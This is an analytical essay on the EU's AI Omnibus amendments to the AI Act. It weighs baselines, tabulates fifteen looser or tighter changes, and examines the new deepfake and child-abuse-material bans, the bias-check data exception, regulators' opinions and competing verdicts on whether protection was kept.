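All five questions contain the word "same", so the answers depend on what the analyst compares the new rule with. For the AI Omnibus, the baseline could be the Act as lawmakers wrote it in 2024, the Act as authorities would have enforced it, or the Commission's proposal of November 2025.

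| Change | Against the 2024 text | Against likely enforcement | Against the Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk duties | Looser | Undecided | The same latest dates, but no earlier start |
| Register of self-exempted systems | Looser | Looser | Tighter |
| AI literacy duty | Looser | Undecided | Tighter |
| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | Tighter | Tighter | Tighter |

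The legislators look best when the final text is compared with the Commission's proposal, because they restored several provisions that the Commission had wanted to delete. This comparison shows what Parliament and the Council achieved in the negotiations, but it is a poor way to judge protection, because a text can be stricter than the proposal and still weaker than the law it amends.

Measuring against likely enforcement comes closer to what people would have experienced. If no one would have enforced the rules in 2026, a job applicant lost little when lawmakers postponed them. But this baseline requires guessing how the rules would have been enforced. It also rewards neglect, because a government that fails to appoint an enforcement authority makes any weakening in its next amendment look smaller.

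The table in the next part uses the 2024 text as its baseline. Anyone can look up that text, and the lawmakers' promise in recital 2 refers to it. Using it may overstate the practical loss from the later start dates.

### Fifteen changes in the AI Omnibus

| Change | What differs from the 2024 text | Does an equivalent rule apply? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy, Article 4 | Firms must support literacy but need not ensure a sufficient level | No | Looser |
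| Start of the high-risk duties, Article 113 | 16 months later for Annex III, 12 for Annex I | Only in part, such as data protection and product safety law | Looser |
| Exemption for older systems, Article 111(2) | Cut-off 16 months later for Annex III, 24 for Annex I | Only in part, as above | Looser |
| "Safety component", Articles 3 and 6 | Some indirect dangers drop out, as do products assessed only for other risks | Only in part, through product law | Looser |
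| Machinery, Annex I | The Act's direct duties no longer apply | Promised by August 2028 | Undecided |
| Overlap with product law, Article 2(13) | The Commission may limit duties that another law matches | Required, but the Commission has until August 2027 to name the cases | Undecided |
| Documentation by small mid-caps, Article 11 | Simplified form with the same elements | Not needed | Neutral |
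| Fundamental rights assessments, Article 27 | Deployers may refer to a data protection assessment | Yes, in data protection law | Neutral |
| Monitoring plans, Article 72(3) | Voluntary template in place of a binding one | Only the general monitoring duty | Looser |
| Register of self-exempted systems, Annex VIII | No grounds and no list of countries | Authorities can request the full assessment, the public cannot | Looser |
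| Fines for small mid-caps, Article 99(6a) | Lower ceilings for most infringements | No | Looser |
| AI Office, Articles 75 to 75d | Detailed inspection powers, wider fines, daily payments | Not needed | Tighter |
| Rights bodies, Article 77 | Access to more information, but through another authority | Depends on each body's other powers | Undecided |
| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, Article 5 | Two new bans since 2 December 2026 | Not needed | Tighter |
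| Sensitive data for bias checks, Article 4a | More organisations may use such data | The same safeguards apply to them | Undecided |

Seven of the fifteen changes loosen the rules, two tighten them, two are neutral and four are undecided. Counting rows gives each one equal weight, so the result depends on how the analyst divides the changes into rows. If the AI Office's inspections, cost recovery, wider fines and daily payments each had a row, and so did each of the two bans, six rows would be tighter instead of two, even though the law would be the same.

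The choice of rows also matters. The table leaves out the four extra months for marking the output of older generative systems, a loosening that expired on 2 December. It also leaves out one of the law's clearest simplifications. A body that assesses products and wants approval under both the AI Act and a product law can now file a single application, where the product law provides for this, but still has to meet the requirements of both.

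The row on fundamental rights assessments is another. Under Article 27, certain deployers, such as public bodies, must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before they use it. Many of them must also write a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. The European Parliament and Council now let them insert parts of that document, or refer to them, where it already answers the question. The deployer still has to answer every question, so all five answers in this row are yes. The AI Office must also develop a questionnaire, including an automated tool. If that tool fills in standard answers, it could make the assessments less meaningful. An authority can check for this by counting how many assessments from different deployers contain identical paragraphs.

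Of the changes rated looser, the later cut-off for older systems is probably the most serious, because some systems will never have to comply. The later start comes next, though that rating is the most open to challenge because it depends on the choice of baseline. The lower fine ceilings and shorter register entries affect fewer people or remove less. But the lack of technical standards does not justify these two changes, because neither a fine nor the list of countries in a register entry depends on them.

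### The new bans

The two new prohibitions are the clearest tightening in the law. Point (ba) of Article 5(1) bans AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, videos or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. Point (bb) bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply to selling and using such systems.

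A general image generator can produce almost anything, so lawmakers had to decide when its provider is responsible. Article 5(1a) bans providers from placing two kinds of system on the market. The first is intended to make such material, for example an app that advertises "undressing" people in photos. The second makes it as a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification, and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Recital 12 lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse.

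Suppose a company sells an ordinary photo editor, and users discover that a simple request makes it remove the clothes from people in any picture. If the company has no filter, it breaches the ban. If it has a state-of-the-art filter that a few users still get around, it probably does not, as long as it fixes the problem once it learns of it. If someone downloads an open model and retrains it extensively for this purpose, the person who then offers the altered system to others is responsible, not the original developer.

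The ban on use applies only to deployers who act in order to make such material. The Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities as deployers, so a pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home is outside this ban, although criminal law may apply. The ban also excludes cartoonish depictions, lawful testing of a system's safeguards, and edits that do not increase exposure, such as a new background.

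Some of this conduct was already illegal. In recital 14, the European Parliament and Council describe the bans as aligned with existing EU directives on child sexual abuse and on violence against women, which deal mainly with the people who make or spread the material. The bans add a duty on the companies that supply the tools, backed by the Act's highest fines. One company's filter can prevent more cases than prosecutors can pursue one by one, so the duty increases protection even where the conduct was already a crime.

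To measure the effect, researchers could count the undressing tools available in the EU through app stores and websites, and test general image generators with a fixed set of prohibited requests, getting legal permission where needed. They would need to compare the results with a count from before 2 December 2026, so archived listings from that autumn will be valuable.

### Sensitive data for bias checks

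Testing whether a program treats ethnic groups differently usually requires knowing which people belong to which group. EU law treats data on ethnic origin, health, political opinions and similar matters as "special categories" that organisations may process only under narrow exceptions. Article 10(5) of the 2024 Act contained one such exception, for providers of high-risk systems that needed the data to detect and correct bias.

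The Omnibus moves that exception to a new Article 4a and extends it to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, and to deployers of high-risk systems. Now that the exception is outside the postponed chapter, providers of high-risk systems can also use it to prepare before their duties begin. The conditions are the same for everyone:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
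- technical measures limit the re-use of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes;
- only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it;
- no other party receives or sees the data;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends;
- its records explain why it needed sensitive data.

Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* describes the Commission's looser proposal, which would have let providers and deployers of systems that are not high-risk process the data "to the extent necessary". The legislators restored the 2024 Act's limit, "strictly necessary", and applied it to these providers and deployers as well.

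Restoring "strictly" can change what a company has to prove. Suppose an online shop wants to know whether its program offers worse prices to customers from minorities. The shop could argue that using its whole customer file, with each person's ethnic origin, is "necessary" because it gives the most accurate answer. To prove that this is "strictly necessary", it would have to show that a smaller sample would not be enough. The condition about other data also limits such use, so the restored word probably reinforces that limit rather than being the only barrier.

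The final clause is tighter than the Commission's proposal, but compared with the 2024 text it increases one risk and may reduce another. It lets more organisations hold sensitive data, which creates more copies that someone can steal or misuse. It also lets more of them look for discrimination that would otherwise stay hidden. For example, an employer can now test whether a ranking tool works worse for disabled applicants in its own recruitment, which the tool's provider may never have examined. Article 4a(2) does not require such checks, so the benefit depends on how many organisations choose to do them.

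The condition that no other party may see the data could also keep the number low. As worded, it may prevent a small employer without a statistician from handing the file to an outside auditor. Data protection authorities could settle the verdict in a few years by sampling the records that organisations must keep and counting how many organisations processed sensitive data under Article 4a, how many found and corrected a bias, and how many suffered a breach.

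### What independent bodies have checked

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) adopted a joint opinion on the proposal on 20 January 2026, before the vote. The EDPB brings together the national data protection authorities, and the EDPS oversees the EU's own institutions. In their press release, they supported the aim of solving practical problems with the Act but insisted that administrative simplification must not lower the protection of fundamental rights (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

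Pingen reports in *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* that extending the bias exception was a central concern for the EDPB and EDPS. They wanted to confine it to cases where the processing is strictly necessary and the risk from bias is sufficiently serious, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports. They also recommended keeping an obligation on companies to ensure AI literacy, according to Mondaq's *EDPB, EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation*, and voiced concern about the delay to the high-risk duties.

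The legislators followed part of this advice. They restored strict necessity and limited the new exception to biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, which comes close to a seriousness test. They kept a literacy duty on companies but replaced "ensure" with "support". They adopted the delay anyway. The opinion is the closest thing to an independent review of the law's effect on rights, but it covers the proposal, not the final text. Data protection specialists wrote it, and they are not the obvious judges of physical safety risks, such as whether AI in a machine could injure a worker.

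An impact assessment would have covered all the hazards together. The Commission did not carry one out, saying the amendments were technical. In a recommendation on earlier proposals, the European Ombudsman cites the EU institutions' agreement on law-making, under which the Commission assesses initiatives with "significant economic, environmental or social impacts". The Commission estimates that postponing the high-risk duties saves firms up to €204 million a year. A measure that saves firms that much seems likely to have a significant impact on others too.

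A full assessment might also have finished after the date that the Commission wanted to postpone, because the high-risk duties were due to begin less than nine months after the proposal. It also would not have covered what Parliament and the Council added later, such as the bans and the transfer of machinery. The Commission could still have done a short assessment of the delay alone, estimating how many people it would leave without protection.

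The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has criticised the Commission for skipping such steps before. She investigated three proposals that the Commission had treated as urgent: the first omnibus (Omnibus I), a law on migrant smuggling, and changes to the common agricultural policy. Her decision on the three cases records that the complainants objected to the lack of impact assessments and were not convinced that urgency excused it.

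European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found several shortcomings in how the European Commission prepared urgent laws, which together amounted to maladministration. She found that the Commission had not fully justified the urgency to the public or documented why it departed from its own rules. It gave its departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft of Omnibus I. It published the supporting evidence for the smuggling law late, and the evidence for the agricultural changes only after lawmakers had approved them. Anjinho announced the findings in November 2025, and the Commission responded in February 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making*.

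The European Commission defended its approach by arguing that impact assessments and consultations take a lot of time and money, and that in urgent cases it instead publishes a working document with the evidence within three months.

The AI Omnibus was not among the three cases, and the Commission gave a different reason for skipping its impact assessment, so the findings do not show that the Commission prepared this law improperly. A hasty procedure also does not prove that a law protects people badly. But the missing assessment makes changes in protection harder to measure, because it would have recorded in advance what protection the Commission expected to keep and how it would check. Without that record, analysts have to reconstruct the baseline afterwards, and each side can choose the one that suits it.

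### Can simpler rules raise compliance?

Defenders of simplification argue that more people may follow a rule they understand better, and that a slightly weaker rule that most firms obey can protect more than a strict one that many ignore. A clause-by-clause comparison leaves out this effect on compliance.

There is good evidence for the first half of this argument. In experiments with Belgium's income taxpayers, published in 2021, Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and colleagues found that simpler letters from the tax authority raised compliance, and did so more cheaply than ordinary enforcement. The tax itself stayed the same, so this was simplification in the strict sense. The results may not carry over to software companies, which differ from individual taxpayers and face a harder task in documenting a hiring tool than in filing a return.

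OECD data suggest that strictness and paperwork are largely separate. In 2018, a country's score on the stringency index had a correlation of only 0.15 with the administrative burden that its environmental permits and licences placed on firms. There seems to be room, then, to cut paperwork without changing the rules. But the data compare a few dozen countries at one moment, so they do not show what happens when a particular country cuts paperwork.

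Neither finding supports the second half of the argument, that a weaker duty can protect more people. That happens only if compliance rises enough to offset the weaker duty. Suppose a strict duty prevents ten harms a year at each firm that obeys it, and 40 of 100 firms do. It prevents 400 harms a year. A duty that is 20% weaker prevents eight per firm, so it prevents more harms only if more than 50 firms obey. Whether simpler AI rules would raise compliance that much is unknown, but the Commission could test this for the simplified documentation form by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the small providers that volunteer and counting how many required elements each half leaves out.

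### Four rival verdicts

The European Parliament and Council maintain that they kept the level of protection. One looser clause with nothing in force to replace it is enough to refute that claim, and the table contains seven, measured against the 2024 text. The lawmakers' defence that standards and authorities were missing is a serious argument, but it applies only to the start dates.

Raposo considers the changes mostly cosmetic and thinks they only bought time. Much of the table fits this reading, since most of the high-risk duties survive word for word, but the permanent exemptions, the new bans and the AI Office's powers do not. Raposo also makes the wider complaint that the Act overregulates. The table cannot confirm or refute this, because it shows only what has changed since 2024, not how the Act compares with a lighter law the EU could have written.

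Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that digital-rights groups think the simplification drive goes too far, while industry thinks it is too slow. Both judgements concern more than the AI Omnibus. The digital-rights groups also have the GDPR in mind, which the EU had not amended when Stan wrote in July 2026. Companies were reacting to around a dozen omnibus bills on subjects from chemicals to defence. The 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies that Politico spoke to called the drive too slow, too costly and too complicated. Martynas Barysas of the employers' federation BusinessEurope told Politico that the effort was "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks.

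Lost protection and saved costs are separate quantities, and a law can do badly on both, so critics on both sides of the AI Omnibus can be right about the same clause. Deleting the list of countries from the register, for example, saves providers very little and makes supervision harder. Complaints from both sides therefore do not show that the AI Omnibus has found the middle, though politicians often read such complaints that way.
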